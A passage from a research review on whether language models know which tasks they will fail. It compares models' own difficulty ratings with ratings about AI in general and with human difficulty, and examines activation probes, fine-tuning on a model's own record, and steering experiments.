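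These ratings lose most of their predictive value when Opus's two ratings are added to the prediction, though they remain statistically significant. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the ratings largely keep their predictive value, but effort then adds less than a tenth of what it adds to length alone. If a model has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question in the easier set, an effort rating one standard deviation higher lowers that chance to about 42% in the analysis with length alone, but only to about 53% in the analysis with Opus's ratings. An outside model given only the question could therefore supply most of the useful information in the effort ratings.

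On the easier set, effort adds 0.020 when Opus's rating of difficulty for a person is included and 0.008 when its rating for an LLM is included instead. Including both makes almost no further difference. This suggests that the part of the models' own ratings that predicts failure is closer to a rating of difficulty for AI in general than to one for a person. On the harder set, the two kinds of difficulty are harder to separate, because including either of Opus's ratings removes most of what the models' own ratings had added.

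This comparison covers only the part of a rating that predicts failure. If a model also rated questions as demanding because people find them hard, even though it solves them easily, the regression would mostly not show this. Detecting it would require predicting the ratings from both the model's own failures and people's results. Opus's ratings of how hard a question is for a person can't replace those results, since even the newer Claude Opus 5 matched real examinees' results only moderately well in one of the medical exam studies by Xiong and colleagues.

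Self-knowledge may explain what the models' own ratings still add, but there are other possible explanations. Opus rated each question with a single whole number from 1 to 10, which is a noisy measure of difficulty. Controlling for Opus's ratings therefore removes only part of the influence of general difficulty, as with the noisy temperature readings in the ice cream example. The models had also just answered the question when they rated it, so their ratings could reflect signs of trouble in the attempt that any reader would notice.

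The analysis could also understate self-knowledge. If a model knows that it will fail a question and most other models fail it too, the analysis will attribute the model's prediction to Opus's rating of the question's difficulty for an LLM. A better control was already available, because all 12 models had answered the same questions. For each model, the failures of the other 11 would measure how hard a question is for its peers, replacing Opus's guess. The questions on which the model did better or worse than those peers would then show whether its ratings contain anything specific to it.

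## Is the self-assessment about this model or about AI models in general?

AI models tend to fail the same tasks, so a general idea of what is hard for AI can predict a model's failures without any information specific to that model.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more such agreement between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. As models improve, it may therefore become harder to separate what is difficult for one model from what is difficult for its peers.

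The overlap is far from complete, though. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A model with self-knowledge could therefore still report difficulties that not all the other models share.

### Predicting accuracy by subject

Blandfort and Pawar ran nine evaluations on six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models. They counted each frontier model twice, once with reasoning and once without. Eight of the evaluations concern behaviour, such as giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. The ninth, called Capability, is closest to difficulty. It measures accuracy on 20 MMLU questions in each of 57 subjects. They used 34 subjects to choose their prompts and kept the other 23 for the final results.

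The model predicted its accuracy on each subject in two ways. In the first, it saw only a description of the subject and the test. In the second, it saw each of the 20 test questions and predicted whether it would answer correctly, and the average of these predictions became its predicted accuracy for the subject. Predicted accuracy is a difficulty rating on a reversed scale, since a prediction of 60% means an expected failure rate of 40%. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the model's measured accuracy across subjects.

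| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | −0.10 | 0.62 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions a lot, but asking about the model itself rather than AI in general made almost no difference. Other models' measured accuracy was a far better guide than any of these predictions, with a correlation of 0.83.

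The other models' average did better than the model's own prediction because averaging cancels errors. Taken one at a time, another model's predictions about itself fitted the model's accuracy at 0.40, barely worse than the model's own 0.43. If k predictions each correlate with the results at r, and with one another at ρ, their average correlates with the results at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With r at 0.40 and ten or eleven models, a ρ of about 0.36 is enough to give 0.62. The other models therefore don't need information specific to the model they happen to predict.

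The remaining advantage of 0.03 for a model's own predictions is also doubtful. The advantage was 0.17 on the 34 subjects used for tuning, and Blandfort and Pawar wrote down beforehand that they expected it to reappear on the other 23, but it mostly disappeared.

Using the models' names didn't help either. Six models, given only descriptions, predicted their own and one another's accuracy by name. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.16 for themselves and 0.15 for the other models. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better (0.29 to 0.50) than Llama 3.3 did (0.07).

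### Can a model leave itself out of its answer?

When a model is asked about another model, its answer may still reflect its own difficulty with the questions. In a further test on the tuning subjects, the six models saw the exact questions and predicted how a named model would do. Their predictions about themselves correlated at 0.41 with their own accuracy. Their predictions about another model correlated at 0.21 with that model's accuracy, but at 0.28 with their own.

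Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a question, its own processing of the question influences its prediction, no matter whose performance it is predicting. They attribute most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.21 to this influence. By their numbers, however, it accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.20 gap, and the rest appears only when models predict their own results. The rest is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because it comes from the same tuning subjects as the advantage that later disappeared.

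The leak still matters because a rating for "AI in general" could be partly self-referential if the model bases it partly on its own processing of the question. Equal scores for the two questions would then be weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem.

### How much was there to know?

A model can show self-knowledge only where its results differ from those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation is specific to one model with

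model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between this model's results and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the data allow. On Capability, the share is only about 0.04. With r at 0.83, that implies a ceiling of about 0.85, so the other models' average predicts this model's results almost as well as the data allow.

If a model knew exactly how its accuracy differs from its peers' and nothing else, its predictions would correlate with its measured accuracy at about 0.17 (√0.04 × 0.85). With 23 subjects, the standard error of one model's correlation is about 0.2, so even perfect knowledge of this kind would be hard to detect. The lack of an advantage on Capability is therefore very weak evidence that models don't know their own strengths.

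The share is small partly because the evaluation averages over 20 questions. Two models can each get 15 right in a subject but miss different questions, and the averages would hide the difference. A model's rating of a single task could in principle reflect such differences.

The null result is more informative on evaluations where models differ more. One evaluation measures whether an airline booking agent breaks company rules when a customer pressures it. Its model-specific share is about 0.97, but models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11, although each model had just seven conditions to predict. Across all nine evaluations, models' predictions from exact material fitted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. Frontier models showed no clearer sign of distinguishing their own tendencies from other models'.

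The one small exception was that predictions about the model itself still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after controlling for the other models' average behaviour. Most of this came from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to pushback, not from Capability. Such a correlation is not enough to show self-knowledge.

### Training a model on its own record

Models may lack self-knowledge only because nobody has trained them to have it. A simple first step is to show a model its past results. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their measured accuracy in other subjects, the correlation between the models' predictions for new subjects and their actual results was only 0.10. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an outside analyst and made predictions from the same records, the correlation was 0.19.

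Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on records of their own behaviour. The records covered the models' answers to a large set of yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behaviour, not their accuracy. Each training example contained several similar questions, the prompt "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?", and the model's measured rate as the right reply.

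The test was to predict how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This difference varies a lot between models. The test used 40 categories of question kept out of the training. All four models improved. The correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B.

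But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. A model's descriptions of itself and its ordinary answers come from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing one can change the other. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama 3.3's behaviour changed the most of the four models, but its predictions matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

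Training a model on its own failures could cause the same problem, because it might change which tasks the model fails. The developer would have to measure the failure rates again before judging the ratings.

The training didn't consistently improve the correlation on Capability. With the exact questions shown, the correlation rose in six of eight comparisons and fell in two, with changes from −0.18 to +0.29. With only a description, it fell slightly in most cases. Since the records were about answering yes or no, we can't infer from this what training on failures would do.

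A different kind of training had a narrower effect. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but it became no better at predicting how it behaves across many situations. They tentatively suggest that the model already computes something about its next reply while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to a report. Nothing it computes for a single prompt would represent its average behaviour over hundreds of prompts. If they are right, a model should find it easier to learn to rate one task than to describe its strengths in general.

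### When another model is the better judge

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) recorded which MMLU questions Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly, then trained each model to predict both its own results and the other's. They used about 10,000 questions for training and about 3,500 others for testing. In one version, the predictor was given only the question, as in a difficulty rating collected in advance, and in the other it was also given the answer from the model whose result it was predicting. The table shows the AUROC.

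| Whose results | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

With the answers visible, Qwen predicted whether Llama was correct much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. A model that knows the right answer can compare it with the answer it sees. Qwen also judged Llama's answers more accurately than its own, probably because a model tends to make mistakes on questions it doesn't know the answer to.

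Hiding the answers removes most of this benefit and makes the task more like rating difficulty. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the two models then predicted Llama's results about equally well, with 78.2% of Qwen's predictions correct and 77.6% of Llama's. But Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "correct" would do as well.

The AUROC values are more useful because they don't depend on how often Llama succeeds. Given only the question, Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's on Qwen's results and 0.006 higher on Llama's. After adjusting for Qwen's higher AUROC overall, each model has an advantage of about 0.01 on its own results. The same calculation gives 0.01 or less for two pairs of smaller models. Advantages this small could be due to chance and would hardly matter in practice.

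Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models that had no such training. On average, the models predicted their own correctness with an AUROC of 0.69, and other models' correctness equally well. Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of each of the other four models better than that model predicted its own, and its lowest AUROC was for its own correctness.

Much of what Xiao and colleagues' trained predictors learned applied to models in general. Training Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once gave better predictions than training a separate copy on each model's record (an AUROC 0.041 higher on average). The combined predictor even did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, than a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853).

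In another version, the predictor received the question and the chosen option, but not the name of the model that chose it. Removing the name reduced the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. In both comparisons, the predictor received an answer, so part of its success came from checking answers rather than judging difficulty.

### Can agreement hide self-knowledge?

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like these can miss real self-knowledge. Suppose Llama and Qwen each have an internal signal of whether they will succeed. If the two models usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, Qwen's signal can also predict Llama's results. The two signals would then predict Llama's results equally well, even though Llama's signal is private.

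Their experiment used probes, which are small predictors trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at the end of each question, before any answer. They trained probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations and the others used another model's.

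The target's own activations had no reliable advantage on the full set of questions. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A probe that relies on the other model's success signal will predict the wrong result on these questions.

The training data included all the questions because, in a set of only disagreements, the two models' results would always be opposite. A probe trained on that set could have predicted the target's results by reading the other model's signal and reversing it, again without any access to the target.

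The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with the target's own activations than with those of the best other model, on the questions where the models disagreed. The results come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The first three rows are sets of factual questions, and the last is competition mathematics.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
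|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| HotpotQA | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| MATH | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, measured as a share of the distance from the best other model's probe score to a perfect score. For example, if the best other model's probe scores 0.50 and the target's own probe scores 0.534, the target's probe has closed 0.034 of the remaining 0.50, or 6.8%.

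Most of the factual advantages are statistically significant but small. The percentages imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on all factual questions. Most of what a probe can detect before the model answers is therefore difficulty that the models share. The part private to each model is real, but it predicts hardly better than guessing when two models disagree.

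The test also favours the target's own activations, because it keeps only the questions on which the other model's signal is misleading. This doesn't undermine the finding that activations contain something specific to each model, because the other model's signal would not mislead in this way if activations contained only shared difficulty. But the advantage of using the target's own activations is larger on these questions than it would be on an ordinary set, where other models' activations did about as well.

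A probe that predicts success may also be detecting whether the model judges its answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where a model judged a wrong answer correct or a correct answer wrong. In one example, a model gave 197 as the product of 14 and 14 and put the probability that this was right at 0.86. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, measures built to separate right answers from wrong ones often ranked wrong answers that the model had accepted above correct answers that it had rejected.

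Lu read the activations after the answer, so the result may not carry over to probes that use only the question. If it does, part of the private signal could be the model's estimate of its chances of success. A rating based on that estimate would still be about the model itself, but it would be wrong whenever the estimate was wrong.

### Why recall might differ from reasoning

Ashuach and colleagues explain their results by a difference between factual recall and mathematics. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on its particular training, including how often the fact appeared in its data. Two models of similar ability can therefore recall different facts, and neither can tell from the question alone what the other can recall. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, such as the number of steps, which any capable model can identify.

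Measurements at different layers fit the explanation that the private signal comes from the model searching its memory. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable from about the tenth to fifteenth layer, and grew from there. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any layer, and on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the other models' activations usually gave better predictions. The GSM1K result is uncertain because each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 questions, compared with more than 2,500 for MATH.

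Topic familiarity accounts for much of the signal on factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues gave a model only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. Some of this familiarity must be shared across models, because an obscure film appears rarely in any model's training data.

The length of the answers suggests another explanation. The models had at most 32 tokens for a factual answer and 2,048 for a mathematical one. By the end of the question, a model may already have retrieved a fact or failed to, but it can't yet have made an error partway through a long calculation. Mathematical failures might therefore be just as specific to each model, but not yet detectable in its activations when the probe reads them. Repeating the test partway through the solution would help to separate these explanations, although the rating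 would no longer be made before the model attempts the problem.

### Evidence from tasks other than difficulty

Researchers have also looked for privileged access in other kinds of self-report, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. It cites a positive result from Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger.

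Other experiments found no consistent advantage when models predicted or explained their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When both had learned from the same records, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) concluded that the explaining model's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

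Self-simulation might reconcile some of these results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could pass a test like Binder's by internally working out the reply it would give and reporting a feature of that reply. This would be privileged access in one sense, because another model can't recover the reply from the prompt. A model could rate difficulty in the same way, by trying to recall an answer and checking whether it produces one.

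Self-simulation should work best when the answer is short enough for the model to produce while reading the question. That would fit the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for facts but not for mathematics. Self-simulation would also fit the finding that a model's own processing influences its predictions about others. No experiment here has directly tested the link between self-simulation and these results.

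### What the missing human results could change

Blandfort and Pawar, Xiao and colleagues, and Ashuach and colleagues did not compare models' predictions with how often people solve the same questions. Their results can therefore show that a prediction is not specific to one model, but not that it describes AI in general. Models might instead predict low accuracy in a subject because people find it hard.

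If models based their predictions on how hard tasks are for humans, the pattern on Capability would be much the same. A model's predictions about itself and about AI in general would be about equally accurate. Both would fit other models about as well as the model that made them, and averaging them across models would make them more accurate. The correlations of 0.43, 0.40 and 0.62 are compatible with either account. In the closest existing comparison, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate difficulty for a person and for an LLM, but they also lacked measured human results.

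Given only a description, models predicted an accuracy for "capable AI agents in general" that was 15 percentage points below their own measured accuracy. The reason for this gap is also unclear. The models may have learned about AI from text describing older, weaker models, or they may have based their predictions on which subjects people find difficult.

The missing comparison would not require new predictions, because Blandfort and Pawar have published theirs. It would require 13,800 human answers if 30 people from a stated group answered each of the 460 questions in the 23 test subjects. Researchers could then check whether predictions about "you" and about "AI agents" still correlate with the models' results after controlling for human difficulty. With 20 questions per subject, they could also make the same comparison for single tasks.

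## What does a model carry inside that a rating could draw on?

For school mathematics contests, there are results from both humans and models on the same problems. *Easy2Hard-Bench* includes 3,975 contest problems, each with a difficulty that Ding and colleagues calculated from the share of students who solved it. Two studies led from the University of Oxford used these problems to look for difficulty in models' activations instead of in what the models write. If the activations contain information about both how hard a problem is for humans and how likely the model is to solve it, a rating could draw on either.

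### Training a probe

A probe takes a model's activations and predicts a quantity such as difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues give the model a problem in its usual chat format and stop it before it writes anything. At that point, every layer of the model holds a list of more than a thousand numbers for each token. They take the list from one layer and one token near the end of the prompt, where the model has already read the whole problem, and multiply each number h by a weight w:

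prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D

D is the length of the list. Training finds the weights that make this sum as small as possible over the training problems:

Σ (true value − prediction)² + α (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_D²)

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could fit its 640 training problems perfectly and still fail on new ones, because it has more weights than problems to learn from. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every layer, several token positions and eight values of α. They kept the combination that did best on 160 further problems and tested it once on another 2,975.

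A probe can use the same activations to predict human difficulty if it is trained on students' results, or the model's own success if it is trained on the model's success rates. Neither probe requires the model to contain anything like a difficulty score, because activations also represent a problem's topic and vocabulary. A probe can learn from its training labels that problems about inscribed circles tend to be harder than problems about percentages.

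### Human difficulty is easier to read

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 60 models, 56 of them on the contest problems. The probes' Spearman correlation with human difficulty ranged from 0.82 for the worst model (half a billion parameters) to 0.88 for the best (70 billion). They estimate that a model ten times larger closes only about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. These figures are slightly inflated, because they chose each model's best layer and token position using the same 500 problems they reported results on. But the later study, which used separate test problems, found almost the same range.

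Probes for difficulty on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, reached at most 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty derived from language models. However, the two sets differ in more than the source of their labels. The contest problems range from middle-school questions to university-hosted tournaments, while GSM8K problems are much more alike and so harder to rank by any standard. The GSM8K difficulty scores also pool results from thousands of models, so they describe difficulty for AI in general and not for the model under study.

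The later study avoids both issues by measuring each model's own success rate on the contest problems. The table shows how well the probes' predictions correlated with each target.

| Model | Human difficulty | Own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
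| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Much of the human-difficulty result could come from the wording of the problems, since the predictor that uses only their words reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks that a predictor accounts for. The words alone account for 68% to 79% as much of this variation as the probe does for human difficulty, but only 38% to 54% as much for a model's own success. The activations therefore add proportionally more when predicting a model's own success, even though the probe's correlation is lower there.

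The information a model's activations add may not be specific to that model, because Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations predicted its success in mathematics at least as well. On factual questions, activations may add very little. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictors that use only features of the prompt, including the category of question. The probe predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better, a difference within the noise.

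A stricter test would keep the probe from succeeding just by recognising the type of problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes such a test for difficulty probes, in which researchers train the probe on every task but one and test it on the one left out. For the contest problems, a researcher could leave out one contest at a time or calculate the correlation within each contest.

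### Why the weaker signal is the better predictor

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the own-success probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than human difficulty did, at all three reasoning settings. This is consistent with the table, which compares how well activations predict two different things, while the new result compares two ways of predicting the model's failures. Similarly, someone might judge height by eye more accurately than weight, but their rough estimate of weight would still be a better guide to weight than their estimate of height.

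How hard people find a problem is a limited guide to how hard it is for a model, because people and models fail on partly different problems. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, estimated how hard problems were for 32 AI models. These estimates correlated at 0.55 with the human-based ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and at 0.42 with the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition math problems.

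Human and model difficulty also overlap less as a model improves. With GPT-OSS on its low reasoning setting, the own-success probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at about 0.65, compared with about 0.45 on the high setting, where the model solves more of the problems that students find hard.

The probe has an advantage in the comparison with human difficulty because Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on the model's own record, and any predictor trained on that record can learn which topics the model does badly on. The words-only predictor trained this way predicted failures on the contest problems with an AUROC of 0.69 at the low setting and 0.63 at the high one, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for the probe. The model's difficulty therefore isn't simply human difficulty, but the result does not establish that the probe found something only this model has, since Lugoloobi and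 colleagues did not test whether other models' failures would predict GPT-OSS's failures equally well.

### Does more reasoning hide the signal?

As GPT-OSS's reasoning budget grows, the correlation for its own success falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's success harder to predict from its activations. Part of the fall comes from how they measured success.

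Noise lowers the correlations more for GPT-OSS than for the Qwen models, because GPT-OSS had five attempts per problem and the Qwen models had 50. But all three GPT-OSS reasoning settings had five attempts, so this mainly affects the comparison with Qwen.

Ties are a more likely cause of the fall between settings. Five attempts allow only six success rates, and as the model improves, more problems tie at the top rate, which lowers the highest correlation a probe can reach. The table shows this limit for the contest problems, assuming GPT-OSS either always solves or always fails each one. The limit comes from converting a perfect AUROC to a Spearman correlation, as before, using the share of problems for which GPT-OSS's most frequent answer across five attempts was correct.

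| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Highest possible correlation | Actual correlation | Actual as a share of highest | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.3% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 0.79 |
| Medium | 77.8% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 69% | 0.74 |
| High | 83.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.69 |

In this extreme case, ties would explain most of the fall, although the model still fails a sixth of the problems at its high setting. In reality the model solves some problems only some of the time, so there are fewer ties and they explain less of the fall.

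AUROC has no such upper limit, and it also fell, from 0.79 to 0.69. The test problems included almost 500 failures even at the high setting, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The probe did get worse at separating the contest problems that GPT-OSS solves from those it fails.

The effect isn't general, though. On GSM8K the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.68, but on MATH it was 0.85 at both the low and high settings. The paper's summary figure, a fall from 0.78 to 0.64, averages these two sets with 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a harder American contest. GPT-OSS failed only two of those 30 at the high setting, and the AUROC based on those two failures was 0.375. Without the AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

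Some decline would make sense, because the probe reads the activations before the model could make a mistake partway through a long solution. A rating collected before the attempt would have the same limitation.

### What training does to the two signals

Lugoloobi and Russell also studied a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as it was trained by reinforcement learning on 8,890 of the harder MATH problems, with rewards for correct final answers. They trained new probes after every step. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%.

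The human-difficulty probe stayed stable or became stronger, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probe weakened by up to half in the early and middle layers. With the overall training trend removed, training steps with a stronger human-difficulty probe tended to have higher accuracy, while those with a stronger GSM8K probe had slightly lower accuracy.

The GSM8K scores describe how a fixed collection of other models performed, so they don't change when this model's failures do. A model that improves should become less like that collection, so these results don't show that the model loses track of its own difficulty as it learns more about people's. The two probes also used different kinds of problems again, and the training problems resembled the contest problems more than the GSM8K ones. The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat successive training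 steps as separate observations even though each step changes the model only a little. To follow self-knowledge through training, a researcher would have to measure the model's own success rate again at each step and train a probe on that.

### Does reasoning length follow human difficulty?

Most users can't see a model's activations, but they can often see how long its reasoning is. On the contest problems, GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning for problems that students found harder, and this relationship was stronger at higher reasoning settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this holds even for problems well within the model's ability, and conclude that reasoning length reflects how hard a problem is for humans rather than how likely the model is to fail.

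The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. They also found that GPT-OSS wrote more where its success rate was lower, as we would expect if length followed the model's own difficulty. Since students and the model fail on some of the same problems, either relationship could partly explain the other. One way to separate them is to look only at problems that the model solved on every attempt. If length still rises with human difficulty there, the model's failures can't be the reason.

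Even that result would not explain the extra length. A problem that takes fifteen steps needs more writing than one that takes three, whether or not the solver fails it. Students also find long solutions harder, because they have more chances to make a mistake and may run out of time. Length could therefore rise with human difficulty even if the model represents nothing about people. The mazes showed a similar difference between effort and failure, since models used many tokens on them but almost never failed.

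If a model based its rating on the effort it expected to spend, the rating could look human-referenced on these problems even though it described the model's own difficulty. Comparing ratings only with failure rates would miss this, so a study should also record how many tokens the model uses.

### Does a rating use any of this?

Neither Oxford study asked its models to rate the problems, so neither shows whether a rating draws on what the probes detect. People can use this information even if the model doesn't. For example, Lugoloobi and colleagues used own-success probes to choose which of five model configurations should answer each MATH problem, and matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive configuration at about 30% of its cost.

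Changing the activations is a more direct way to find out what a model uses. Lugoloobi and Russell did this by steering, or adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model writes. When they steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", it gave shorter answers, wrote more code and solved more problems. Steering it towards "hard" mostly had the opposite effect. The direction affects behaviour, but perhaps not by making problems seem easier. In their example, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it runs out of space, so the benefit could come from breaking such loops. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help to check this.

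The closest thing to a link between activations and stated ratings comes from how one dataset was labeled. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, and describe its difficulty labels as human annotations. According to *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), however, GPT-4o assigned the labels, following guidelines from Art of Problem Solving, an American mathematics education company. So the probes were predicting one model's stated ratings from the activations of other, smaller models.

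The activations tracked GPT-4o's ratings very well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.87. After Lee and colleagues controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token, the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.43. Much of this relationship therefore seems to come from something as simple as the topic. This fits the exam studies, in which different models' ratings agreed with one another more than with students' results.

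Lee and colleagues also tried to change the difficulty signal by strengthening some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and weakening others. When they tried to make problems look easier to Qwen2.5-7B, one of their three models, changing randomly chosen heads moved an independent probe's prediction more than changing the selected heads did. Results for the other two models were mixed. Lee and colleagues measured how much the models wrote afterwards, but not how hard the models said the problems were.

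Research on stated confidence gives reason to expect a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model reports. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from many places in a model, including places where changing the activations did not affect the stated confidence. Gjølbye and colleagues found a similar result for difficulty. In competitive programming, difficulty affected the path of activations in reasoning models as the models wrote, but had almost no such effect in comparable models without reasoning training. Probes that read difficulty before the writing began showed no matching difference between the two groups.

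A model can also hold separate signals for the confidence it states and the confidence its behaviour implies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with a calibrated confidence measure. Activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the calibrated measure, but the two predictions were largely independent. Activations at the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, predicted almost none of the variation in either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites related work and calls the problem a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the information but its words don't reflect it.

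Some of this gap may exist because probes learn from many more labelled examples than the models see. In *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), four open models had to classify what kind of outside help a request needed, such as a search or a calculation. Probes got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the models did substantially worse when they had to state the answer. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw four examples in the prompt, so the models may simply not have learned where the researchers drew the boundaries. A difficulty probe trained on hundreds of students' results has the same advantage over a model asked to choose a number from 1 to 10 without any examples.

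A direct test looks feasible. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that steering models along probe directions changes the numerical ratings they give their own states, though difficulty isn't among the examples it discusses. It also warns that asking for a rating changes the state that the probe measures. A researcher could train both probes on the contest problems, ask the same model to rate each problem's difficulty for itself and for students, and then steer along each probe's direction to see which ratings change. The researcher should record the activations after the model has read the rating question, because the signal may differ when the model is about to solve the problem.

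### Is human difficulty borrowed from training text?

Models could have learned what people find hard from text about difficulty, which is plentiful for contest mathematics. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* publicly rates problems from 1 to 10 by contest and position within the contest. The first ten problems of the AMC 10, a contest for students in tenth grade and below, are rated 1 to 1.5, and the last five 3 to 4.5. An average Problem 3 or 6 at the International Mathematical Olympiad is rated 9. A model that recognises where a problem comes from could therefore rate it without analysing the mathematics.

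Other sources rate individual problems. Chen (2025) publishes personal ratings of olympiad problems in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, and Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* calculates ratings from people's attempts on a learning platform. The contest organisers publish the share of students who solved each problem.

Human scales can also enter training indirectly. *Omni-MATH* (2024) takes its difficulty levels from Art of Problem Solving and uses GPT-4o to fill in the missing ones. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) prompts a model to act as an olympiad coach and score candidate training problems on the same scale. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) uses the scale to teach models to adapt their reasoning to a problem's difficulty. Such training could teach a model to match the length of its reasoning to human difficulty ratings, although nothing indicates that OpenAI trained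 GPT-OSS this way.

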